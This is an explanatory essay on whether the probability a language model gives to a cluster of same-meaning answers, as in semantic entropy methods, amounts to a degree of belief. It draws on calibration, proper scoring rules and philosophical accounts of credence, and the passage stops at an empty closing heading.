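# Whether the probability a language model gives to a meaning is a credence

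## How sampled answers are grouped by meaning and given a probability

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes, for every item in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that this item comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write their answers by repeatedly drawing the next item according to these probabilities. Models produce false statements as fluently as true ones, so users and researchers would like a measure of how far to trust an answer, and the probabilities are an obvious candidate.

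A language model assigns probabilities to strings, which are exact sequences of characters, but a reader cares about what a string means. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed asking the model the same question many times, grouping the answers that mean the same thing, and adding up the probability in each group. Each total lies between 0 and 1 and belongs to something close to a proposition, a statement that is either true or false. Philosophers call such a number a credence, or degree of belief, when it describes a person. Researchers disagree about whether a language model's number is also a credence, and much of the disagreement concerns how the number is produced.

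### From tokens to strings

A language model's vocabulary is made up of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given a prompt, the network computes a score for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The program draws one token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the program draws a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a preset length (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*).

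Each of these probabilities is conditional on everything that came before, so the probability of a whole string is a product. Writing x for the prompt and s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on for the tokens of the string s:

p(s|x) = p(s₁|x) × p(s₂|s₁, x) × p(s₃|s₁, s₂, x) × …

The string probability of an answer is the probability that the model writes that exact sequence of tokens after the prompt, including the token that ends it. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the answer is "It's Paris". With invented figures, the model might give "It" a probability of 0.5, then "'s" 0.9, then "Paris" 0.95, then the end of the answer 0.94. The string probability is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.94, or about 0.40. The first token lowers the result most, because the model could just as well have begun with "Paris". That reflects uncertainty about how to word the answer, not about which city is the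 capital.

The product of the word probabilities shrinks as a sentence gets longer. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of fifty words with a probability of 0.8 each, whose product is about 0.000014. (Programs add logarithms instead of multiplying so that such small numbers don't round to zero.) A long sentence can therefore be very improbable as a string even when the model would almost never write anything that contradicts it.

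### One meaning, many strings

The probability of a particular wording depends not only on its length but also on how many other wordings express the same meaning. A model that might write either "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital" has to divide its probability among these and every other way of stating the fact. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this effect in the context of multiple-choice tests. Strings for the same concept, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a finite amount of probability. If only one of them is listed as an option, the right answer can score lower than a wrong one with fewer synonyms.

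*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the effect. For each listed option, it subtracts the probability of the listed string from the total probability of all strings with the same meaning, then adds up these differences to get the amount of competition. In its example, the right answer is "whirlpool bath", but unlisted strings draw probability away from it and the model predicts "puddle".

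The same problem arises when a model answers freely instead of choosing from a list. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from the Oxford group behind the method, distinguishes a model that can phrase one answer in many ways from a model that might give many different answers. Both spread their probability over many strings, but only the second gives a reason to doubt the answer.

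### Sampling, clustering, adding up

Kuhn and colleagues' procedure has three steps, the first of which is to sample several answers to one question from a single unmodified model. They used OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters, on trivia questions and questions about a supplied passage. They tested up to twenty answers per question but found little gain beyond ten, so they usually sampled ten. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) revised the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. They also sampled ten answers per question, but used chat models and sentence-length answers.

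The second step sorts the answers by meaning. Two answers mean the same if each implies the other, a test called bidirectional entailment. "Paris, which lies on the Seine" implies "Paris", but "Paris" implies nothing about a river, so strictly the two differ. The test has to include the question, because the word "Paris" is not a statement and implies nothing by itself. As replies to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" imply each other.

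To test whether two answers mean the same thing, Kuhn and colleagues used a second, smaller model, DeBERTa-large, which classifies pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The program adds the question to each answer and passes the pair to the classifier in both orders. The answers count as having the same meaning only if the classifier returns entailment both times. The first sampled answer starts the first cluster. The program then compares each later answer with one member of every existing cluster, adding it to a cluster if they match and starting a new cluster if none do.

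Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand for each of the two datasets, and the classifier matched their labels in 92.7% of cases on the trivia questions and about 95% on the other dataset. The classifier's mistakes affect the resulting probabilities, as do the errors from estimating with only a few samples.

Other methods can replace the classifier. Farquhar and colleagues mostly asked GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, whether one answer entailed the other. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, had a strong model extract a short standard answer from each reply, so that "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" both become "Paris". *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses the distance between the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent sentences, instead of entailment. All these methods are meant to produce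 a partition, in which every possible string belongs to exactly one cluster.

The third step adds up. The cluster probability is the sum of the string probabilities of all strings s in a cluster c:

p(c|x) = Σ p(s|x), over all strings s in c

Semantic entropy then measures how widely the cluster probabilities are spread:

SE(x) = − Σ p(c|x) log p(c|x), over all clusters c

The entropy is zero when one cluster holds all the probability, and it is greatest when every cluster has an equal share.

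Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of France. Let the model write "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4, and "London" with probability 0.1. With each string counted separately, and with natural logarithms, the entropy is

−(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.4 log 0.4 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.35 + 0.37 + 0.23 ≈ 0.94.

The first two strings mean the same, so they merge into one cluster with probability 0.9. The entropy falls to

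−(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.09 + 0.23 ≈ 0.33.

If "Rome" replaces "It's Paris" and the three numbers stay the same, the entropy over strings is again 0.94. No two answers now share a meaning, so there is nothing to merge and the semantic entropy is also 0.94. The entropy over strings therefore doesn't distinguish the case where the model nearly always gives the same answer from the one where its answers are split between cities.

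The value of an entropy depends on the base of the logarithm. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) uses base 2, which gives the result in bits, so the Paris figures would be 1.36 and 0.47 bits. The number of samples also limits the entropy. With five answers, the maximum is 2.32 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 5, which occurs when all five differ in meaning.

In practice, a cluster's probability is an estimate, because the cluster contains every string that would express its meaning and nobody can list them all. Where string probabilities are available, one can add up those of the sampled answers in each cluster and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. Where they are not, as with many commercial models, Farquhar and colleagues count the sampled answers in each cluster. If seven answers out of ten fall into the Paris cluster, its estimated probability is 0.7.

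Keeling and Street describe how researchers infer a model's confidence from such counts. Suppose researchers ask a model a hundred times who directed *Fight Club*. If it names David Fincher 95 times, they infer that its confidence in Fincher is around 95%. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, they infer a confidence in Fincher of only about 40%.

### What a credence is

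That inference goes from how often a model writes something to how strongly it believes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident in a proposition has a credence of 0.8 in it. The credence is in the proposition itself, regardless of how the person words it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) stresses that the closer a credence is to 1, the harder the belief should be to give up when new information conflicts with it. The encyclopedia also links credence to action, in the simplest case through betting. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a proposition should find $75 an acceptable price for a bet that pays $100 if the proposition is true.

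Philosophers disagree about what a credence is. As Keeling and Street explain, mentalists take credences to be real mental states that, together with desires, cause behaviour. Behaviourists take them to be constructs that a theorist derives from an agent's choices, without claiming anything about what goes on inside the agent. On either view, a credence is more than how often someone says something, since people repeat many sentences they do not believe.

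Three properties make a number behave as a credence should, and each is open to measurement in a language model.

Credences are **coherent** if they obey the axioms of probability across logically related propositions. No credence can be negative. Credences in mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case must sum to 1. The credence in a proposition must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person who violates these axioms by having a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. By the betting rule, this person would pay $75 for a bet on the proposition and $30 for a bet on its negation. Exactly one of the bets pays out $100, so the person loses $5 whatever happens.

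For a single question, cluster probabilities satisfy the probability axioms automatically, because the clusters do not overlap and the program rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Satisfying the axioms in this case is therefore not evidence that the model itself is coherent. A more informative test compares the probabilities from different questions whose answers bear on each other, such as a question about a proposition and a question about its denial.

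Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, define **calibration** as the condition that, among answers with a confidence of q, the proportion of correct ones is q. For example, about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Calibration is a property of a model's answers to a collection of questions, not of a single answer, and the same model may be calibrated on one collection but not on another. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 and was right half the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help anyone tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Wang and Zhang therefore also ask for discrimination, which means that correct answers should rank above incorrect ones.

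**Stability** means that the probability stays the same when the question is reworded without changing its content. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a medical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" express the same assessment of a patient. Under one prompt, the phrases receive 0.45 and 0.15. Under a reworded prompt with the same information, they receive 0.20 and 0.40. The more probable phrase changes, but the sum is 0.60 both times. Grouping by meaning removes the instability in this case, but it may not in others, because rewording can just as easily move probability between meanings as between phrases.

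A model can have some of the three properties and lack others. The table illustrates this with three imaginary models and the proposition that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The first three columns of numbers give the cluster probability of answers that mean "yes". The last column gives the share of "yes" answers with a cluster probability of 0.7 that were correct, across many direct questions about other films.

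| | "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" | "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" | "Did someone other than Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" | Correct when at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 70% |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 50% |
| Model C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 70% |

Model A is incoherent because the probabilities it gives to the proposition and its denial, 0.7 and 0.5, add up to 1.2. However, the probabilities of its direct answers match how often those answers are right, and rewording makes no difference. Model B is coherent and stable but overconfident, because the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are right only half the time.

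Model C is unstable because adding the words "is it true that" lowers the probability it gives the proposition by 0.3. It may still be coherent within each style of question, if the denial gets 0.6 when it also begins with "is it true that". It can also still be calibrated, since calibration is an average over many questions and a lower probability on this film may be offset by a higher one on another. A strict reader could object that giving a proposition two probabilities at once already breaks the axioms. Keeping stability separate is useful in practice because Model C would pass a test of coherence that used one fixed wording.

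None of the three properties settles by itself whether a credence is present. People have credences even though they regularly fail all three tests. The person in the betting example, for instance, has credences that are incoherent. No one supposes that an insurer's mortality table believes anything, yet it is coherent, does not change with the phrasing of a question, and is calibrated if the actuaries did their work properly.

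### A number for the question and a number for the answer

The clusters can be summarized in two ways. Semantic confidence, as Nakkiran and colleagues use the term, is the probability of the most probable cluster, which is 0.9 in the Paris example. Semantic entropy, which is 0.33 in that example, measures how spread out the probability is over all the clusters.

In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) distinguish an uncertainty score U(x), which depends only on the question x, from a confidence score C(x, s), which also depends on a particular answer s. They compare uncertainty to the variance of a bell curve, which describes the whole curve, and confidence to the distance of one prediction from the centre, which describes that prediction. Semantic entropy is an uncertainty score in this sense.

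In the film example, semantic entropy cannot be a degree of belief in any one of the three propositions about who directed the film. A believer would have a credence in each. With 40 answers for Fincher, 35 for Coppola and 25 for Tarantino, the entropy is 1.08. If Tarantino had 40 answers and Fincher 25, the probability for Fincher would drop from 0.40 to 0.25, but the entropy would still be 1.08, because the formula takes no account of which cluster has which probability.

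The semantic confidence also doesn't determine the entropy. A question with two clusters at 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of 0.67. If the leading cluster stays at 0.6 and four others have 0.1 each, the entropy is 1.23. Someone deciding how far to trust the leading answer would see the same semantic confidence in both cases but very different semantic entropies.

The cluster probability is therefore the candidate for a credence. Semantic confidence is the probability of the leading answer's cluster, and the other clusters have their own probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues can directly test whether semantic confidence is calibrated, for example whether the leading answer is right 70% of the time when semantic confidence is 70%. Kuhn and colleagues did not test calibration. They held that estimating the total probability of all the ways to state the correct answer was intractable for free text,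 and instead judged semantic entropy by how well it ranked right answers against wrong ones.

An entropy also describes a set of answers rather than any particular one. Farquhar and colleagues computed the entropy from ten varied samples, but they marked a separate answer right or wrong, drawn at a setting that favours the most probable tokens. Wang and Zhang describe this as common practice for uncertainty scores. The score in such a design is a warning about the question, and it applies to the marked answer only because that answer responds to the same question.

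### The question

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France, and the answers meaning "Paris" have a cluster probability of 0.9. That number could be the model's degree of belief that Paris is the capital, or only the rate at which the model produces text with that meaning, for whatever reason, given that prompt and those sampling settings. It could also be something in between, a measurement from which an observer could infer a confidence with further evidence. The distinction matters little for Paris, because the model nearly always writes the true answer. It matters for questions where a model might write an answer often because its training text repeated it, the prompt's wording favored it, or later training rewarded a settled way of answering. In those cases, what role would the probability have to play, and what would have to be true of the model, for the probability to count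 as a credence?

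## The case that a cluster probability is the model's credence

A degree of belief is a degree of belief in a proposition, but the 0.9 for Paris is a probability of text. Grouping answers by meaning removes most of this mismatch, because each cluster holds the answers that express one proposition in reply to a given question. Philosophers generally take a proposition to be whatever a sentence expresses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), so "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one.

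For yes-or-no questions, *Are language models rational?* turns the idea into a definition of credence. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of every reply that assents, from "yes" to "I couldn't agree more". Do the same for every reply that dissents. The model's credence in p is then

cr(p) = assent / (assent + dissent)

If a model gives assent a probability of 0.60, dissent 0.15 and refusals to discuss the matter 0.25, for example, its credence is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15), or 0.8. Refusals are left out of the total so that a habit of declining questions isn't mistaken for doubt. The definition covers only what the paper calls revealed belief, because a model that had learned to lie would give answers contrary to what it believed. Keeling and Street object to formulas of this kind, partly because the formulas discard replies such as "probably".

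### Which accounts of credence it fits

The reading fits best with dispositionalism, the view that to believe something is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. The encyclopedia illustrates this view with Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever is going on inside his head. Philosophers most often cite the disposition to assent, and the cluster probability is the strength of that disposition in a language model. Researchers can measure it far better in a model than in a person, because they can put the same question to the model a thousand times, with no memory of earlier attempts.

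Assent is only one of the relevant dispositions. A believer would also be surprised if the proposition turned out false, accept what follows from it, and rely on it when making plans. People may also withhold assent from what they believe, like the encyclopedia's Muscovite of 1937 who privately thinks Stalin's purges are wrong. Functional accounts likewise require a belief to affect inference and planning. A cluster probability summarises how the model answers one question, and experiments would have to show whether the same probability affects anything else the model does.

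Behaviourists and mentalists give rival accounts of degrees of belief. In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz (2025) defends a third account, that a credence is a thought about how probable something is.

Behaviourists usually construct credences from choices. When an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity, a theorist can represent the agent as maximising expected utility with a unique set of credences. A model answering a trivia question is not choosing between options with stakes, so the cluster probability would count as its credence only if it matched the credences recovered from the model's choices. Konek examines constructions that start instead from comparative beliefs, which are judgements that one thing is at least as likely as another. A ranking of clusters might supply these judgements even if the exact probabilities were wrong.

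For mentalists, the cluster probability cannot itself be a credence, because an observer computes it from many separate runs, and the model doesn't sort its answers or add anything up in any single run. A defender can still say that the number measures whatever state of the network makes nine answers in ten mean Paris. Answer counts alone cannot establish that claim, because it is about the network's internals.

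On Lennertz's account, the cluster probability would not count as a credence, because a credence is a thought about probability. Amy's credence of 0.5 that her package has arrived, for example, is the thought that its arrival is 50% probable on the evidence. A model that names Paris nine times in ten need not represent a 90% probability, and a written "I'm 90% sure" would come closer to being a credence. In the standard objection, a mathematician tells Amy that the package arrived if and only if some mathematical statement is true. She knows that her evidence settles the matter, so the evidential probability is 0 or 1, yet a credence near 0.5 seems reasonable. Lennertz replies that Amy can accept a middling probability as a guide to action without believing it. If the objection succeeds, credences need not be thoughts about probability, and this reason for excluding the cluster probability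 fails.

### What pretraining rewards

None of this gives a reason to expect the number to be a good degree of belief. The best available reason comes from how developers train base models, which are trained only to predict text. A scoring rule grades a forecaster by comparing the stated probability with what happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the distribution from which the outcome is drawn, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well.

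Pretraining uses log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take a case with two outcomes, one of which occurs with true frequency p, and let q be the stated probability for it. The expected loss is

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

and its slope is

dL/dq = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

The denominator is positive for any q between 0 and 1. The slope is therefore negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss is lowest only at q = p, and overstating or understating p increases it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) proves the same result and notes that complete confidence in a wrong answer receives an infinite penalty.

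Other rules behave differently. The table gives the expected loss for an outcome that occurs 70% of the time. Absolute error is the distance between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Squared error is the square of that distance. Zero–one loss is 1 if the outcome the forecaster thought more likely fails to occur, and 0 otherwise.

| Stated probability | Log loss | Squared error | Zero–one loss | Absolute error |
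|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.639 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

On average, log loss and squared error are lowest when the forecast equals the true frequency. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out, zero–one loss is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives the same score to any two forecasts on the same side of one half. Absolute error rewards a forecaster for claiming certainty.

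*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) states that the result for log loss holds for any number of outcomes, so it covers a whole vocabulary of tokens. The result also extends to meanings. The loss on a string is the sum of the losses on its tokens, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. A model that reached the minimum loss everywhere would give each string its true frequency after the prompt, and each cluster the total frequency of its strings. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) recommends such rules as training criteria because they push a model towards calibrated predictions.

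Epistemologists use the same family of rules to assess people. Strictly proper rules are now the most common measures of how accurate a set of credences is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*. It also quotes the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who held that if someone thinks the same way about all yellow toadstools, their best degree of belief that one is unwholesome is the proportion that are. Pretraining similarly pushes a model's probabilities towards frequencies.

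The frequencies, however, are frequencies of text. Suppose that 70% of the texts that answer a certain question name Sydney as the capital of Australia and 30% name Canberra. A model gets the lowest loss by giving Sydney a probability of 0.7. That is an ideal credence that the next words will name Sydney, but a bad credence that Sydney is the capital. The argument from scoring therefore also needs the premise that how often texts give an answer roughly matches how often such answers are true. That premise has to come from the theory of why base models are calibrated.

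*Are language models rational?* argues that a false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining oneself as the head chef of a French restaurant. In pretraining, the standard for a model's internal states is whether they help predict the data, so a false picture of the world that predicted the text better would be a success. The paper concludes that models with pretraining alone do not generally have beliefs, but that later training for truthfulness can give their internal states truth as an aim.

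The defender's position is awkward because the scoring argument works best for base models, while the argument from truth works best for models after post-training, when developers have adjusted the token probabilities so that the model's outputs earn more reward. Both arguments might apply to a model pretrained on text that its developers selected for being true, and *Are language models rational?* allows that such a model could have beliefs.

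### What researchers mean by confidence

Many researchers already write as if a model's probabilities were credences. Keeling and Street quote Lampinen and colleagues, who write that the probability of a model's top answers "can be interpreted as a kind of confidence measure". They also quote Ye and colleagues, who compare two models with equal scores to two students who choose the same exam answer with different degrees of certainty. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) adopts the Bayesian treatment of belief as a quantity with a function and tests how a model's confidence responds to evidence. Confidence and accuracy were high when the evidence fitted the question, and confidence was low when the evidence was irrelevant.

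Keeling and Street argue that when researchers say a model is 95% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, they generally mean it literally. Such statements look like descriptions of a fact about the model, and researchers support them with measurements, as they would for a fact. The statement can't be shorthand for a claim about which token comes next, because the proposition concerns a film. Nor can it be shorthand for a useful number that engineers extract and calibrate, because then it wouldn't matter whether the number reflected anything in the model, and researchers who want honest models say that it does matter. They worry that a model might merely imitate a well-calibrated person, which makes sense only if the model's own confidence is separate from what it imitates.

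Keeling and Street also think that researchers mean the mentalist kind of credence, because the researchers' evidence is reported confidence and answer frequencies rather than consistent choices, and they expect it to reveal something about the model's processing. This argument is persuasive about what the researchers mean, although Keeling and Street allow that some of them may speak loosely. It doesn't bear on whether the researchers are right, and it means they are making the version of the claim that is harder to prove.

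Keeling and Street concluded in 2024 that language models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They set aside models' own reports, because training teaches models to mimic people who have credences. The more promising argument is that credences best explain what models can do, such as moving through a simulated space by text commands and then describing its layout. But statistical patterns in language might explain the same ability. Small classifiers can use a model's internal activations to predict, better than chance, whether a statement is true. This suggests that the model carries information about truth, but that information need not be a belief, let alone a proposition paired with a number.

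### What the view requires of the number

If the cluster probability is a credence and the model's credences are good, it should be calibrated, coherent across related questions and stable when someone rewords the question. The case for coherence can rest on accuracy rather than betting. Model A in the earlier table gave 0.7 to the proposition that Fincher directed *Fight Club* and 0.5 to its denial. Its total squared error is 0.34 if the proposition is true and 0.74 if it is false. Lowering both numbers by 0.1 reduces the error in both cases, to 0.32 and 0.72. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that whenever credences break the probability axioms, some other set of credences is more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be.

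Failing these tests would not refute the view outright, since people fail them too, and *Are language models rational?* treats coherence as a standard for credences rather than part of what they are. But if the cluster probability changed with every rewording, it would be hard to say which value was the credence.

For the probability to be a credence, the model must also use it. Smolin and Wilder (2026) provide newer evidence on this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They tested whether a single hidden quantity could account for a model's answers to many different requests. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 separate prompts, three asking for a probability and thirteen asking for a decision, including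 bets at stated odds.

Smolin and Wilder then inferred one number between 0 and 1 for each case from the probability answers and used it to predict the decisions. They also inferred the number from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. For the most capable models, the predictions scored 0.8 to 0.95 at ranking outcomes, where 0.5 is chance. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. Allowing a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. This is good evidence that capable models behave as if they had degrees of belief, at least in decisions with two possible states of the world. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether behaving this way amounts to having degrees of belief.

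The hidden number is not a cluster probability, and the two could differ widely. In the statistical model, the log-odds of choosing an action are α + β times the log-odds of the hidden number. The frequency of the choice equals the hidden number only if α is 0 and β is 1. If α is 0 and β is 5, a belief of 0.7 produces the action about 99% of the time. The strongest models came closer to this pattern, almost always acting when the belief passed a threshold. People do the same. Someone who is 70% sure of rain every morning takes an umbrella almost every day, not on 70% of days.

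Smolin and Wilder studied decisions, so free answers to factual questions may not follow the pattern. If they do, a model with a credence of 0.7 in Fincher would name him nearly every time, and the cluster probability would be close to 1. The view therefore holds only if models give answers in proportion to their beliefs. Training with log loss encourages that, but rewarding correct answers favors always giving the likeliest one. Suppose each film has two candidate directors and a credence of 0.7 is right 70% of the time. A model that always names the likelier director is right 70% of the time, while one that answers in proportion to its credences is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

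## The case that it only describes what the model tends to write

Sceptics deny that a cluster probability is a degree of belief, though they accept how researchers compute it and what it predicts. If nine sampled answers in ten mean that Paris is the capital of France, the model will probably keep giving that answer about nine times in ten.

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates the view with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone finishing other people's sentences about the coin would write "heads" as often as those people do. Someone rewarded for predicting the next toss correctly would say "heads" every time. Someone asked for the chance of heads would say 60%. All three may know the same facts, but only the last person's answer gives the chance of heads.

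Wagner and Abend argue that a model's output probabilities resemble the sentence-finisher's rate after pretraining and the predictor's rate after instruction tuning. They consider it a category error to read either as the chance that something is true. They cite a finding that models favour heads even when the prompt states that the coin is fair. A habit of writing "heads" explains this more simply than the mistaken credence a defender could propose, since the prompt already contains the right answer.

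### Three bridge principles

Keeling and Street argue that inferring a model's credences from its probabilities requires a "bridge principle", because the probabilities attach to tokens and credences attach to propositions. They test three such principles. Each applies to a prompt s that asks the model to affirm or deny a proposition X, such as "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" As an invented example, suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, "Absolutely" 0.10, "No" 0.15 and all other replies 0.25.

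The **simple bridge principle** equates the credence with the probability of one word:

cr(X) = p(Yes|s)

This gives 0.50. But a model can affirm the proposition with other words, such as "sure" or "absolutely", and there is no reason why its confidence in Fincher should depend on "Yes" alone.

The **additive bridge principle** sums over every token t that means the same as "Yes":

cr(X) = Σ p(t|s), over all t equivalent to "Yes"

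This gives 0.60. Keeling and Street draw the principle, which formally states that summed probability is credence, from Kuhn and colleagues' grouping of replies by meaning. They reject it because a model also gives some probability to replies that neither affirm nor deny the proposition, such as "triangle" or "Basingstoke". The totals for yes and no therefore add up to less than 1, here 0.75, so they cannot be coherent credences in a proposition and its denial.

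The **normalised bridge principle** works like the formula for assent and dissent in *Are language models rational?*, leaving such replies out and rescaling the rest:

cr(X) = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

This gives 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. The formula leaves out "triangle" because that word expresses no attitude to the proposition, but it also discards "probably", "unlikely", "perhaps" and "unsure", which do express one.

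Keeling and Street doubt that a more complicated formula would help. If a model gives "Yes" 70% and "probably" 12%, the percentages and the words each express a degree of confidence, and there is no obvious way to combine the two. They add that any such formula has to favour one wording of the question, because equivalent wordings produce different probabilities.

Hedged replies raise a more serious objection than nonsense replies do. If nonsense replies make up one part in ten thousand of the total, the additive principle is wrong by a trivial amount, and rescaling corrects it. Hedged replies can make up much more of the total, and rescaling doesn't correct the error they cause.

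### What carries over to open answers

Keeling and Street state their principles for yes-or-no prompts, but researchers mostly use semantic clustering on questions such as "Who directed *Fight Club*?" The additive principle extends easily to these questions, with one sum for each director. They note that longer replies allow infinitely many ways of affirming a proposition, so nobody can write out the full sum, but sampling can estimate it.

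Irrelevant outputs also matter little here. An answer like "triangle" forms its own cluster, which has a small share of the total and is easy to remove.

It is harder to decide whether to count refusals. Leaving them out is reasonable if the model declines out of a trained habit, but not if it replies "I don't know", because those replies are the most direct evidence of doubt in the sample. The counts alone do not distinguish the two cases.

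Hedged answers cause a different problem. "Probably Fincher" does not imply "Fincher", so a strict test of bidirectional entailment puts them in separate clusters. No string belongs to both clusters, but the propositions they express can both be true. Because the possibilities aren't mutually exclusive, probabilities that sum to 1 across the clusters aren't thereby coherent credences about who directed the film. Reducing every reply to a short standard answer avoids this only by dropping "probably" and treating the reply as a plain "Fincher".

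An obvious reply is to score the hedges. Researchers already have scales for doing so. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has models choose among ten phrases with fixed ranges, among them "Unlikely" for 0.3 to 0.4 and "Likely" for 0.6 to 0.7. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its values from a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 such expressions. With v(r) for the value of a reply r, a fourth bridge principle would be a weighted average:

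cr(X) = Σ p(r|s) v(r) / Σ p(r|s), over all replies r that express an attitude to X

"Yes" counts as 1, "No" as 0, and each hedge as the midpoint of its range. The table applies these values to the example and varies only what makes up the remaining 0.25.

| The other 0.25 consists of | Additive | Normalised | Hedges scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant words | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "Likely" | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
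| "Unlikely" | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Scoring the hedges makes the result depend on them, as it should. The method is incomplete for open answers, because "probably Fincher" indicates how much confidence to assign to Fincher but not how to divide the rest among other directors.

Treating the weighted average as a measure of confidence also assumes the point in dispute, that answer frequencies measure confidence. A model that answered "Likely" every time would score 0.65, and so would a model that answered "Yes" 65% of the time and "No" the rest. The first model expresses moderate confidence in every reply, but the second never expresses any doubt, so its score is a degree of confidence only if that assumption holds. Scoring hedges therefore avoids discarding those replies, but it doesn't bring the two scales any closer together.

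Wagner and Abend give an example in which two models are asked when Mark Bils was born. One answers with a date, and the other gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. If neither has a better guess, both should give that date every time, so the cluster for the date would have a probability near 1 in both cases, and the difference in confidence would appear only in the wording.

### The missing mechanism

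Keeling and Street also consider using answer counts over many trials as evidence of a model's credences, without any bridge principle. Sampling settings such as temperature can distort the counts, but Keeling and Street think a researcher can avoid this by keeping the settings that match training. They still object that nobody has described a mechanism that would make a model's answer frequencies reliably reflect its credences.

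People trust a mercury thermometer because they know that mercury expands by a fixed amount for each degree. Researchers don't have this kind of knowledge about a language model's confidence. They know how scores become token probabilities and how those become answer counts, but they don't know whether a state of 70% confidence in Fincher, if the network has one, produces scores that make it write "Fincher" 70% of the time rather than 55% or 99%. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that work based on repeated sampling, including that of Kuhn and colleagues, usually assumes this link without stating it.

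Defenders can reply that the evidence for people's credences is no less noisy, since psychologists infer them from what people say and choose. Keeling and Street themselves find it plausible that people tend to report figures close to their actual credences, though any single report may be inaccurate.

The comparison shows that noise alone is no reason to reject the measurement, but not that frequency is the right thing to measure. A person who is 95% sure and reports 93%, 96% and 95% on different days is giving noisy estimates of a credence, and averaging them recovers it. The sampled answers in a cluster are flat statements that Fincher directed the film, not estimates of anything, and a person who was 70% sure would normally make that statement every time.

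People sometimes choose in proportion to the odds. Wagner and Abend note that humans tend to add randomness to their choices even when they are trying to predict correctly. So a mind's answer frequencies could follow its credences. Whether a given language model's do is an empirical question, and anyone inferring credences from noisy behaviour has to know how the noise arises. Smolin and Wilder had to estimate from the data how their hidden number was related to the models' decisions.

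### What imitation would produce

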